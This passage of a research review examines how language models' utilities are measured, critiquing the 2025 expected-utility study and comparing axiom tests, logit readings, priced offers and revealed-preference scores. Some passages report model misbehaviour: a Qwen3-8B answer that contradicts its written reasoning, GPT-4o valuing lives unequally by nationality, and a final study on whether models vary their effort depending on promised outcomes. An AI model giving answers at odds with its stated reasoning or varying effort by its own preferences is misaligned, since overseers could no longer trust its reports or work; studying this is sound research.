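The expected utility loss on implicit lotteries also falls as MMLU scores rise, but the correlation is weaker (−67.6%, compared with −87.4% for standard lotteries). If all 23 models are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from −85% to −37%. If similarities within model families reduce the effective sample size to eight, the interval runs from −94% to +5%, so there may be no trend.

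Mazeika and colleagues infer that models use more than a "plug-and-chug" approach to probabilities and take the underlying events into account. The prompt contains no probabilities to put into a formula, but a model could also get a low loss without taking into account who might win. If it assigns a utility of about 0.7 to every option that describes a Democratic victory, the event's utility will match the probability-weighted average of the candidates' utilities, whatever probabilities anyone assigns to them.

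The size of the losses gives some reason to suspect an effect like this. The loss axis runs from 0.2 to 0.9 for implicit lotteries and from 0.3 to 1.0 for standard ones. It would be surprising if models averaged more accurately when they had to guess the probabilities. A simpler explanation is that the possible outcomes of the implicit lotteries were closer together in utility, which leaves less room for error. Events whose possible outcomes differ widely in utility would make a better test. For example, "The Federal Reserve changes interest rates" could mean a rise or a cut, and a model may value these very differently.

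### Where the probabilities came from

Computing the loss requires a probability for each candidate. Mazeika and colleagues don't say where they got these probabilities in either the February 2025 or the NeurIPS version of the paper. They might have estimated them themselves, taken them from a forecasting site, treated every candidate as equally likely, or asked each model.

The source matters because the right choice of probabilities can hide almost any error. Suppose there are only two possible Democratic winners, Adams and Baker, and the model's utilities are 0.2 for an Adams win and 0.8 for a Baker win. If p is Baker's chance of being the winner, given that a Democrat wins, the predicted utility of the event is

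0.2·(1 − p) + 0.8·p = 0.2 + 0.6·p.

We can solve this for the p that makes the error zero:

| Fitted utility of "A Democrat wins" | Baker's chance that removes the error |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% |
| 0.35 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 100% |
| 0.90 | None (the error is at least 0.10) |

Suppose an event has two possible outcomes, with utilities of 0.2 and 0.8. An event utility of 0.5 fits equal odds, and one of 0.65 fits a 75% chance of the better outcome. If the researchers can choose the probabilities after seeing the utilities, only an event utility below 0.2 or above 0.8 is inconsistent with expected utility.

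The problem gets worse with more candidates. Suppose a model's utilities for the event and its candidates are drawn at random from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The event's utility falls between the highest and lowest candidate utilities a third of the time with two candidates and 82% of the time with ten. Whenever it does, some set of probabilities fits it perfectly. With ten candidates, the average error would be 0.10 if the researchers chose the best-fitting probabilities and 0.84 if they fixed equal probabilities in advance. Nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers chose probabilities to improve the fit, but readers can't tell how demanding the test was without knowing how the researchers set them.

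Taking probabilities from an outside source would avoid this problem, but those probabilities may differ from the model's own. If the forecast gives Baker a 75% chance and the model assigns 40%, the prediction will be off by 0.21 even if the model averages perfectly. Such mismatches could also produce part of the trend. Llama 3.3 70B has a knowledge cutoff of December 1, 2023, eleven months before the 2024 election. Older models have even less information about who might run in 2028, and they also tend to have lower MMLU scores. A single up-to-date forecast would therefore be closer to the high-scoring models' probabilities, and their loss would be lower even if every model averaged equally well.

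### Asking for the probabilities first

The test would be much stricter if researchers measured each model's own probabilities separately and fixed them before looking at the event's utility. They could ask, "Suppose a Democrat wins in 2028. How likely is it that the winner is Baker?" If the model answers 75%, the predicted utility is 0.65. A fitted utility of 0.5 would then be off by 0.15, and nobody could remove that error by choosing different probabilities.

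The question about each candidate's chances has to be conditional on a Democratic win. If a model gives Adams a 12% chance of becoming president and Baker 36%, the chances add up to 48%, so the weights are 25% and 75%. The list also needs an entry for "another Democrat". Suppose the named candidates cover 80% of the probability and have an average utility of 0.6, and the model gives an unnamed winner a utility of 0.1. The event's utility should then be 0.50, but a researcher who left out the unnamed winner would calculate 0.60 and wrongly record an error of 0.10.

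This approach assumes that the probability a model states is the belief behind its choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide some support for this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked the model 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. They then inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of the inferred belief, especially in these models.

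Weaker models did much worse, and their answers to differently worded decisions weren't always on the same numerical scale. Such a model might state a probability of 75% but choose as if it were 60%. So even if researchers measure probabilities separately, the loss could fall partly because stronger models' beliefs are measured more accurately. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can change considerably as it reasons. Since the utility questions require a single-letter answer, researchers should ask for the probabilities without reasoning too.

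*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* offers a way to check stated probabilities.

In this 2026 paper, researchers record a model's stated probability, its action and the true answer, which the model doesn't see. If, among the cases where the model states 70%, the event is true more often when the model acted on it than when it didn't, the model's choices contain information that its stated probability leaves out, so 70% can't have been the belief behind those choices. The 2028 election is a single event that hasn't happened yet, so researchers would have to run this check on many events decided after the model's training data ends.

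Researchers could also infer the probabilities from choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage defined thinking one event more likely than another as preferring to stake a prize on it. Researchers could ask a model to choose between $100 if Baker wins and a 60% chance of $100, then vary the percentage until the model chose each option half the time. This keeps the forced-choice format, but it assumes that the model values the $100 equally whoever wins.

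### Jeffrey's averaging rule

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory starts with lotteries whose probabilities are given, so it doesn't fit an event like a Democratic victory very well. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory fits such events better. Savage had separated the acts an agent can choose, the states of the world it is uncertain about, and the outcomes it cares about. Jeffrey treated all three as propositions, meaning statements that can be true or false. In his theory, an agent assigns each proposition a probability and a desirability.

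The desirability of a proposition depends on the different ways it could be true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are ways that exclude each other and together cover every possibility, Jeffrey's equation is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ given p).

For example, suppose you would go to the beach on a quarter of rainy days and stay home on the rest. If rain at the beach has a desirability of −10 and rain at home has a desirability of 2, the desirability of rain is 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × 2 = −1.

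If p is "A Democrat wins" and each pᵢ is one candidate's victory, this is the rule that the implicit lotteries test. It also suits the prompt's description of the options as "observations about the state of the world". The model is judging how good the world would be if a statement were true, which is what Jeffrey's desirability measures, rather than choosing a president or buying a gamble.

In Jeffrey's theory, every outcome can be divided further. Even "You receive a kayak" covers many possibilities, such as a new kayak or a leaky one, and its desirability is an average over them. This average must be the same however we divide the proposition. Researchers could split the Democratic victory by candidate, and separately by whether the party also wins the Senate, and check that both averages match the event's utility.

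A model might fail because it doesn't take the candidates into account until a question names them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses Jeffrey's framework to study agents that divide broad propositions into finer ones as their understanding develops. A model that answers with one letter may have a rough attitude to the party and more considered attitudes to particular people, without anything making them consistent.

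Jeffrey's rule also allows a strict test that doesn't require asking the model for probabilities. For example, a third candidate, Clark, could have a utility of −0.4. If "Adams or Baker wins" has a utility of 0.65, Baker must be three times as likely to win as Adams. If "Baker or Clark wins" has a utility of 0.5, Baker must also be three times as likely to win as Clark. Adams and Clark are then equally likely to win, so "Adams or Clark wins" must have a utility of −0.1, and "Adams, Baker or Clark wins" must have a utility of 0.44. The model fails the test if its utility for either of these last two outcomes differs from the required value.

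Some distorted utility scales would still pass, because a change in the probabilities can exactly compensate for the distortion. If utilities U and probabilities P satisfy Jeffrey's rule, so do U/(1 + cU) and P·(1 + cU), as long as 1 + cU is always positive and we rescale the new probabilities to sum to 1. Only a separate measurement of the probabilities would reveal the distortion.

### When the model reads options as news

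A model may judge an option by how much better or worse it is than what the model already expects. Something the model is already certain of would then have no value as news, however good it is. This is consistent with Jeffrey's rule if the model compares every option with the same baseline, because a shared baseline only moves the zero of the scale.

A problem arises if the baseline changes between questions. Suppose the model values a Republican victory at −0.35 and a Democratic one at 0.65, and thinks they are equally likely, so its expected utility before any news is 0.15. We measure each option by comparing it with "You receive $10", which adds almost nothing to whatever the model assumes about the election. The model may treat the election as open when the question mentions only the party, but take it for granted that a Democrat wins when the question names Adams or Baker, which would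 raise its baseline from 0.15 to 0.65.

| Option | Value of the implied world | Baseline | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat wins | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Adams wins | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.45 |
| Baker wins | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With odds of 1 to 3, the candidates' measured values average to 0.25 × (−0.45) + 0.75 × 0.15 = 0. The predicted value of the event is therefore 0, but its measured value is 0.50, even though the model's underlying values satisfy Jeffrey's rule exactly. Shifts in the baseline could also cancel a real error and make a model look more consistent than it is.

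Mazeika and colleagues list the lack of a shared baseline as a limitation, but they are concerned with comparisons between models. For instance, a model that believes someone has already cured cancer may give a low utility to the news of a cure. They report little distortion in practice but give no figures, and they suggest that a common baseline would strengthen future work.

For implicit lotteries, a model's choice of baseline matters less than whether it keeps the same baseline in all its answers. Two models with different baselines can both have a loss of zero if each keeps its own throughout. Researchers could encourage a model to keep one baseline by opening every question with the same sentence, such as "Nobody yet knows who will win the 2028 election", including the questions that compare a candidate's victory with $10. If the loss fell, shifting baselines were probably part of the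 original error. The researchers would have to measure the event and all the candidates again with the new wording, because nostalgebraist found in a rerun that spelling out the alternatives can change the utilities considerably.

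## Other tests of whether one utility function explains a model's choices

The expected utility loss depends on how researchers fit the utility scale, which lotteries they choose and, for events like an election, whose probabilities they use. Several papers from 2026 test in other ways whether one utility function explains a model's choices. Some use no fitted scale, and others anchor the scale to money.

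### Testing the axioms one at a time

*Sparks of Rationality* scores models on each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Its questions cover money and morals, and models can answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent". The score for each axiom is the share of cases in which the model's answers satisfy that axiom.

- Completeness: they ask each question twice with the options swapped. The model complies if it picks the same option both times.
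- Transitivity: they ask about all three pairs in a set of three options. A cycle counts as a violation.
- Continuity: they offer a sure $20 against a gamble between $30 and $10, and raise the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. The model complies if it switches only once.
- Independence: they check whether a preference between two lotteries survives when they mix both with the same third lottery.

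Models that reasoned before answering complied with the axioms more often than models that answered directly, across model families and sizes. The models that answered directly often failed even basic requirements, so the researchers used only reasoning models in later experiments. The paper shows the scores for each axiom only in charts.

The continuity and independence results are weaker evidence than they seem, because those prompts tell the model to maximise its monetary gain. The model then only has to calculate that the gamble on $30 beats the sure $20 whenever the chance of $30 is above 50%. In the published independence example, both options have a 33% chance of $10, and otherwise A pays $30 and B pays $20. Anyone who likes money picks A, including people who make Allais's choices. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow an instruction about gambles, not that its own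 preferences over kayaks and horses satisfy independence.

The continuity test measures whether a model prefers a higher chance of the better prize, a rule that follows from the four axioms together. A model that switches back and forth violates this rule. Its choices can't show a violation of continuity because, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, continuity conditions place no restriction on a finite set of choices.

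Another experiment in *Sparks of Rationality* left out the instruction to maximise money. It offered choices between a sure amount and a gamble with a 30% to 70% chance of winning, whose expected value was within 15% of the sure amount. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, switched sharply between the two options at the point where the gamble's expected value equalled the sure amount. The fitted curves showed almost no distortion of the stated probabilities. This is better evidence that a model uses probabilities than any test with only even odds.

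The same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance to a chance with unknown odds. Such a model could do well on standard lotteries and worse on implicit ones, even if its utilities for sure outcomes were accurate.

Qwen3-8B also gave an orderly answer that contradicted its written reasoning. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, the model reasoned that an AI can't receive money, considered what the user might expect, and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B".

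### When noise looks like a violation

An axiom test treats each answer as a preference, so it needs a rule for answers that vary. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) makes this point about transitivity. A model's choice is a distribution over two options, and variation alone doesn't make the model irrational. Researchers have to decide how far the distribution must lean towards one option to count as a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* avoids sampling noise by always taking the most probable next word, but this records a 51% leaning as a firm choice.

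Noise causes a more specific problem for tests of independence, which *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) describes in research on people. In the common ratio effect, people choose the safer of two gambles but violate expected utility theory by switching to the riskier one after the experimenter divides both chances of winning by the same number.

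Suppose an agent follows expected utility with some random error, and chooses the safer gamble 90% of the time. If we divide both gambles' chances of winning by four, the utility difference shrinks to a quarter. With the same normally distributed noise, the agent chooses the safer gamble only 63% of the time. If we ask each question once, the agent switches from the safer gamble to the riskier one in 34% of cases, and from riskier to safer in only 6%. Noise alone can therefore produce what looks like a systematic violation of independence.

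The paper cites a count in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the common ratio effect, so the bias could matter a lot. With a language model, researchers can address this bias by asking each question many times and comparing the majority choices. In this example, the majority choice is the safer gamble in both questions.

### Reading utilities from token probabilities

Researchers can read an open-weight model's logits directly instead of sampling its answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* gave 12 models pairs of investments, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to reply with one letter, without reasoning first. Logits determine choice frequencies by the same formula as in a standard economic model, where an agent adds a random error to each option's utility and picks the option with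 the higher total, so the paper treated the logits as utilities. It read them directly for the seven open-weight models and relied mostly on repeated answers for the five proprietary ones.

This match holds for any prompt, even if the logits are meaningless as utilities. The substantive question is whether an investment keeps the same utility from one prompt to the next. The researchers set six conditions for this, each with a score from 0 to 1:

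| Condition | What the model must do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put its probability on the offered labels | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical investments equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favour an investment with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as an investment gradually improves | 1.000 |
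| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two investments when a clearly worse third is added | 0.122–0.920 |

The last condition concerns adding an option to the menu. Despite the similar name, it is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

The strength of preference appeared at first to be less stable in larger models. Llama 3.1 scored 0.920 on irrelevant alternatives with 8 billion parameters and 0.763 with 70 billion, and Qwen 3 fell from 0.644 with 8 billion to 0.322 with 14 billion. Such a pattern would be hard to reconcile with the 2025 trend.

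Most of this decline comes from the unit of measurement. The score is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in log odds, so a model with larger logits loses more points for the same change in relative value. The paper also estimates how much each model's logits rise for one extra percentage point of expected return, with its measure of risk held fixed. Dividing D by this figure gives the change in terms of return:

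| Model | Score | Logits per point of return | Approximate change, in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.039 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 1.482 | 1.8 |

These conversions are rough because they start from average scores. But after conversion, larger models no longer look worse, and Gemma 4, which had the worst score, shows the smallest change. A clearly worse third option still shifts the comparison by about 2 to 4 percentage points of return, which is a lot when the returns on offer range from 2% to 18%.

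The researchers then fitted a utility function of the form

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive β, between about 0.003 and 0.011. The difference matters in practice. Between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 20% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 35%, a model with the lowest β should usually choose the second and a model with the highest β the first.

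One smooth function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit differences on menus that the researchers selected to measure β precisely, and 48% to 71% on menus drawn at random. The results also depended on wording. Presenting the menus in a compact table instead of sentences reduced Llama 3.1 8B's β from 0.0091 to 0.0002, but hardly changed Qwen 3 8B's.

The researchers also ran a check that the lottery test lacks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with a β of 0.0045, and their method recovered 0.0046 on menus the model had not seen. Researchers could likewise train a model to follow a known risk utility over lotteries and measure its expected utility loss. That would directly measure the noise floor and the effect of a curved scale. The investment menus can't replace the lottery test, though, because they don't give the probabilities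 of particular outcomes.

### Items and priced offers

Measuring utility in dollars avoids the arbitrary unit. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge flights, apartments and hotel rooms on behalf of a described user. In one kind of question, the model gives the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, it sees two items with prices and gives the amount the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

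For example, a model might answer that the user would pay up to $300 for one flight and $380 for another. If the tickets cost $250 and $310, the user gains $50 from the first and $70 from the second, so the price of the second could rise by $20 before the user became indifferent between them. If the model instead answers that the second price must fall by $15 to make the user indifferent, its two kinds of answer disagree by $35 and imply that the user prefers different flights.

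Ford and colleagues asked six models 300 questions each, 15 times per question. They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of product and user description. For each group, they gave each item the dollar value that best fitted all the answers, and measured the remaining error. They then simulated how large that error would be if one set of values were correct and random variation were the only source of error.

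This separates noise from real inconsistency, which the expected utility loss doesn't do. If a group has Q questions and r fitted values, and each question gets n answers with variance s², the expected squared error is

(Q − r)/Q · s²/n + the average squared inconsistency.

Collecting more answers shrinks the first term but not the second. A similar calculation for lotteries could show whether a loss of 0.3 is mostly noise.

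No model's answers fitted a single set of values in every group. Five models failed in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The table gives the average remaining error as a percentage of the typical price, and the share of 48 direct comparisons that differed significantly from the values the model gave the items separately.

| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Comparisons that differed |
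|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% |

Qwen has the fewest significant differences but the largest error on hotels. Its answers probably varied more, which makes a real inconsistency harder to establish. Counting significant differences can therefore make an erratic model look better than a precise one.

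Most of the disagreements didn't change which offer ranked higher. Clear reversals occurred in one to six of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. The models' answers were also inconsistent when the researchers split one change into steps. On four test paths, GPT-OSS's total across the steps differed from its direct answer by an average of 8% of the price with two steps and 36% with sixteen.

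The test assumes that an extra dollar always matters equally to the user. That might not hold for someone with a tight budget, even if their preferences are consistent, especially when hotel prices run from $100 to $1,000 a night. The models were also stating amounts for someone else, so they may not fail in the same way in forced choices about their own preferences. Still, the failures are strong evidence that a utility measured with one kind of question shouldn't be applied to another without checking.

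### Scores that are zero when some objective fits

Andrews proposes scores that require neither dollar values, as Ford and colleagues' method does, nor fitted utilities, as the 2025 study's does. Each score is based on a theorem that some objective could have produced a set of choices if and only if the choices meet certain conditions. The score is zero when such an objective exists and positive otherwise.

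The simplest score applies to stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance. At those odds, someone could sell it a bet on rain for 30 cents and a bet on no rain for 25 cents, each paying 50 cents if it wins. The model would pay 55 cents and get back 50 cents whether or not it rains. The score is the guaranteed loss per dollar staked, counting each bet's 50-cent payout as its stake. Here the loss is 5 cents on a dollar staked, so the score is 0.05.

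A second score applies to purchases at different prices. If a model buys bundle X when it could have afforded Y, and later buys Y when X would have cost less, no ordinary utility function explains both purchases. The score is the proportion by which the budgets in these comparisons must shrink to remove every contradiction. It can miss a contradiction if a rejected bundle costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random avoids this.

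The third score is the closest to the lottery test, because it asks whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain a model's bets. The model buys claims that each pay $1 if a particular event happens. Here are two invented choices, with budgets of $16 and $6:

| | Price of a rain claim | Price of a sun claim | Rain claims bought | Sun claims bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | $2 | $1 | 6 | 4 |
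| Second choice | $1 | $1 | 2 | 4 |

If an extra dollar is never worth more to the model when it already has more money, no beliefs about the weather fit both choices. In the first choice, the model buys more rain claims than sun claims even though rain claims cost twice as much, which makes sense only if it considers rain at least twice as likely as sun. In the second, it buys more sun claims at equal prices, which makes sense only if it considers sun at least as likely as rain.

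The purchase score does not detect this contradiction. The first bundle would have cost $10 in the second choice, when the model had only $6, so choosing the second bundle does not show that the model preferred it to the first.

To measure the size of the contradiction, Andrews multiplies the larger payoff in each comparison by a number e between 0 and 1. The contradiction requires both that 6 is greater than 4 in the first choice and that 4 is greater than 2 in the second. As e falls from 1, the comparison in the first choice fails first, at e = 2/3, because 6 × 2/3 = 4. The score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. If the model had bought 4.4 rain claims instead of 6 in the first choice, the score would be about 0.09.

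Researchers can use this method without first measuring the model's beliefs. They usually need to measure beliefs when the choices are less varied, because the same choice can fit different utilities depending on what the model believes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) explains this problem and therefore asks models for the probability of a medical condition as well as a decision.

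Andrews's third score applies only to money, and a model that enjoys risk can score above zero while following expected utility perfectly. Random errors can also raise the score, so researchers would need to compare it with the score of a simulated agent that is equally noisy but otherwise consistent. Andrews knows of no published test of this kind on language models.

### What an average can hide

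The tests differ in how much they depend on a scale and what they do with noise:

| Test | Does it need a fitted scale? | What does noise do? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility loss | Yes | Raises the loss |
| Axiom tests | No | Can imitate a violation if each question has one answer |
| Token probabilities | No, but some scores depend on the size of the logits | No sampling noise in open-weight models |
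| Items and offers | Yes, in dollars | A simulation separates it from inconsistency |
| Andrews's scores | No | Can raise the score |

An axiom test can also catch a small, systematic violation that barely affects the average loss. Suppose a model follows expected utility, except that it adds 0.1 to the value of anything certain. Every lottery then falls 0.1 below its predicted utility, so the loss is 0.1, a third of the best models' loss in the 2025 study.

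Now suppose that, before the bonus, three prizes have utilities of −1, 0.6 and 1. A gamble with an 82% chance of the best prize and an 18% chance of the worst is worth 0.64. The middle prize for certain is worth 0.7 with its bonus, so the model prefers it. If we replace each option with a 50% chance of that option and a 50% chance of the worst prize, neither is certain, so the bonus no longer applies. The option with the middle prize is then worth −0.20 and the other −0.18, so the preference reverses and the model violates independence.

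Asking about this pair could reveal the violation, but only if the choice probabilities are measured precisely enough. If every option has a noise level of 0.5, the model chooses the sure prize 53% of the time and its mixed version 49% of the time. Researchers would need to sample thousands of answers to establish the reversal, or could read the probabilities directly from an open-weight model. The item-and-offer test would miss the violation because it contains no lotteries.

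### Agreement and conflict with the 2025 trend

The newer results agree with the 2025 study that capable models rank options consistently. Other work also finds that stronger models' choices better match the rules they are given and the probabilities they state. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest model came closest to following the decision rule stated in the prompt. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* allows for any utility function and for random choice. Even so, it found that models' stated probabilities often failed to account for their decisions, though the failures were small for the strongest models.

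Other results seem to contradict the 2025 study. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically varied the details of that study's forced choices and concluded that earlier claims of coherence may have been too strong. Ford and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that one utility function explains a model's choices, even for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. The 2025 study reported a trend toward smaller errors, while Ford and colleagues tested whether errors were zero. On apartments and hotels, the three proprietary models had smaller errors than the three open-weight ones, which is compatible with the trend. The 2025 study also used only one question format in its main experiment. A model can be consistent within that format and inconsistent across formats, so both findings can be true. The newer results do contradict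 the stronger claim that a model has one set of utilities that holds however researchers ask.

The same behaviour can also score differently under different rules. Suppose a model answers "A" whichever option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues average the two orders and record indifference. *Sparks of Rationality* records a violation of completeness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* cancels the effect of position before checking transitivity, but gives the model a reflexivity score near zero if it always answers "A" when the two investments are identical. These differences in scoring may be one reason why models that answer directly look so much worse in *Sparks of Rationality* than in the 2025 study. The models that *Sparks of Rationality* describes in most detail are also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

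The findings on reasoning are harder to reconcile. Ajayi and colleagues agree with *Sparks of Rationality* that models are more coherent when they can reason first. But when four models in the investment study were told to explain themselves before choosing, the pull towards one position grew stronger in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B it also changed direction. Larger logits don't explain this, because the pull also grew relative to the models' response to expected return. It may matter that these models were prompted to explain themselves, whereas *Sparks of Rationality* used models with a built-in reasoning mode. Running the lottery test on one model with its reasoning mode on and off, and reporting the two option orders separately, would show whether reasoning reduces the loss or only makes the answers more decisive.

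## Whether utilities that fit a model's answers also guide its behaviour

A low expected utility loss means a model gives consistent answers to questions about gambles. Mazeika and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that AI outputs "are shaped by utility maximization". People usually call an agent a utility maximiser when it acts to bring about what it values. Their 2025 study supports this conclusion with two further experiments, one on free-form answers and one on whether models value steps towards a good result.

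### Free-form answers

In the free-form experiment, the model answers open questions in its own words, for example which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire. The researchers separately fit utilities to the possible answers, such as each painting surviving, and check whether the model named the one with the highest utility. The share of questions on which models name the highest-utility answer rises with their MMLU score (a correlation of 87.3%) and exceeds 60% for the largest models.

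This is good evidence that the fitted rankings are not just a product of the "A" or "B" format. Its strength is hard to judge because the description of the experiment doesn't give the number of questions or options. Guessing would score 10% with ten paintings and 50% with two. The score could also understate the agreement, since a model that values its top two paintings almost equally would name the higher-ranked one only about half the time.

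A shared cause could explain why a model's choices match its fitted utilities, even if the model isn't maximising utility. If one painting is much more famous than the rest, a model may name it in both formats because its training data mentions it most. The score also depends only on which option ranks highest, and the questions involve no uncertainty, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the model weighs outcomes by their probabilities.

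A stronger test would be to change the utilities and check whether the free-form answers change too. Mazeika and colleagues came close to this when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the forced choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on held-out questions, while its free-form score fell only from 36.6% to 30.0%. If the training changed many of the model's favourite options, its free-form answers must have changed too, which would suggest that the same values drive these answers and its forced choices. But the researchers don't report how many favourites changed, and if few did, the score is little evidence of this.

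### Valuing a step for where it leads

The other experiment uses 20 small Markov processes, which are sets of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Each has two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out and leaves. He gets promoted 70% of the time if he works hard and 20% of the time if he doesn't.

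If a model values the starting states only for where they lead, their utilities should be probability-weighted averages of the final states' utilities, as in the lottery test. Suppose promotion has a utility of 1 and burnout −1. Working hard should have a utility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The researchers find the rewards for the final states that best fit all four utilities, and call the remaining error the instrumentality loss. This loss falls as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −55.6%.

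A model could also pass the test because it assigns high utility to hard work itself, or because its training data usually describes hard work approvingly. Mazeika and colleagues tried to address this by substituting unrealistic probabilities, such as ones that make promotion less likely after hard work. The loss was then much higher and no longer fell as models became more capable. They take this as further evidence that models value some states as means to an end.

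The result is ambiguous. Swapping the two starting states' probabilities should lower the utility of hard work from about 0.4 to −0.6. A model that values hard work for its own sake would keep it near 0.4, so its answers would fit the realistic probabilities but not the unrealistic ones, as the models' answers did. If the prompts included the unrealistic probabilities, the high loss is evidence against the researchers' interpretation, because a model that valued hard work for its consequences should have changed its answers. If the prompts left them out, nothing in them would have led the models to change their answers.

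### Is answering a question a kind of behaviour?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which applies the distinction to language models, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers. Mazeika and colleagues say they rely primarily on stated preferences.

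Critics of the study objected that its free-form questions are hypothetical too. A capable model can recognise that a question about which painting it would save "if you could only save one" doesn't describe a real emergency, because requests with something at stake are usually longer, messier and full of detail about the situation. Mazeika replied that for a language model, saying something is effectively doing it.

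The reply is right that a model can act only by producing text. A software agent, for instance, deletes a file by writing a command. Answering a questionnaire is therefore one kind of behaviour, but this doesn't show that the values behind the answers also affect the commands. For example, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If this exchange rate guided its other behaviour, GPT-4o should apply something like it when a user asks for help dividing a health charity's budget between the two countries. The fitted utilities alone give us little reason to predict that.

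Another defence of studying a model's answers is that hypothetical attitudes matter whether or not anyone acts on them. If someone says they hate people from a certain country, we worry even if they haven't attacked anyone. This is a fair reason, but our worry depends on long experience of how people's words relate to their actions. Researchers are still establishing that relationship for language models.

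Some studies have moved from abstract questions to detailed scenarios, a trend that *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes as a turn towards revealed preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, argue that a detailed scenario isn't enough to reveal a preference. *Alignment Revisited*, for example, first asks a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, then tells it that it controls a trolley heading for five people. Both questions are hypothetical, so Wang and colleagues count both answers as stated preferences.

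Fitted utilities can change with the setting, even when the choices have no real consequences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from one-shot elicitation questions with those estimated from choices in strategic games. The estimates from elicitation questions put more weight on the partner's payoff and, in every model, much more weight on environmental outcomes. Predictions based on them would have overstated how considerate the models were in the games.

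### Promising a model what it prefers

If a model's fitted utilities guide its behaviour, it should put more effort into a task when doing well would bring about an outcome with high utility. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this with the seven models whose utilities it had fitted accurately. The outcomes involve saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, or enacting political policies.

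The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. There were 8,400 comparisons.

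The researchers also needed to know whether the models could write better when encouraged to. They first tried standard tests of mathematics, science and coding, but even a strong instruction to try harder didn't raise scores. They chose the writing tasks because the instruction did make a difference there. In further comparisons, they called the models "world-class" rather than "skilled", or promised to fund something harmful, such as research on bioweapons.

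| Entry whose wins are counted | Compared with | Share of wins, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try harder | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" role | "Skilled" role | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

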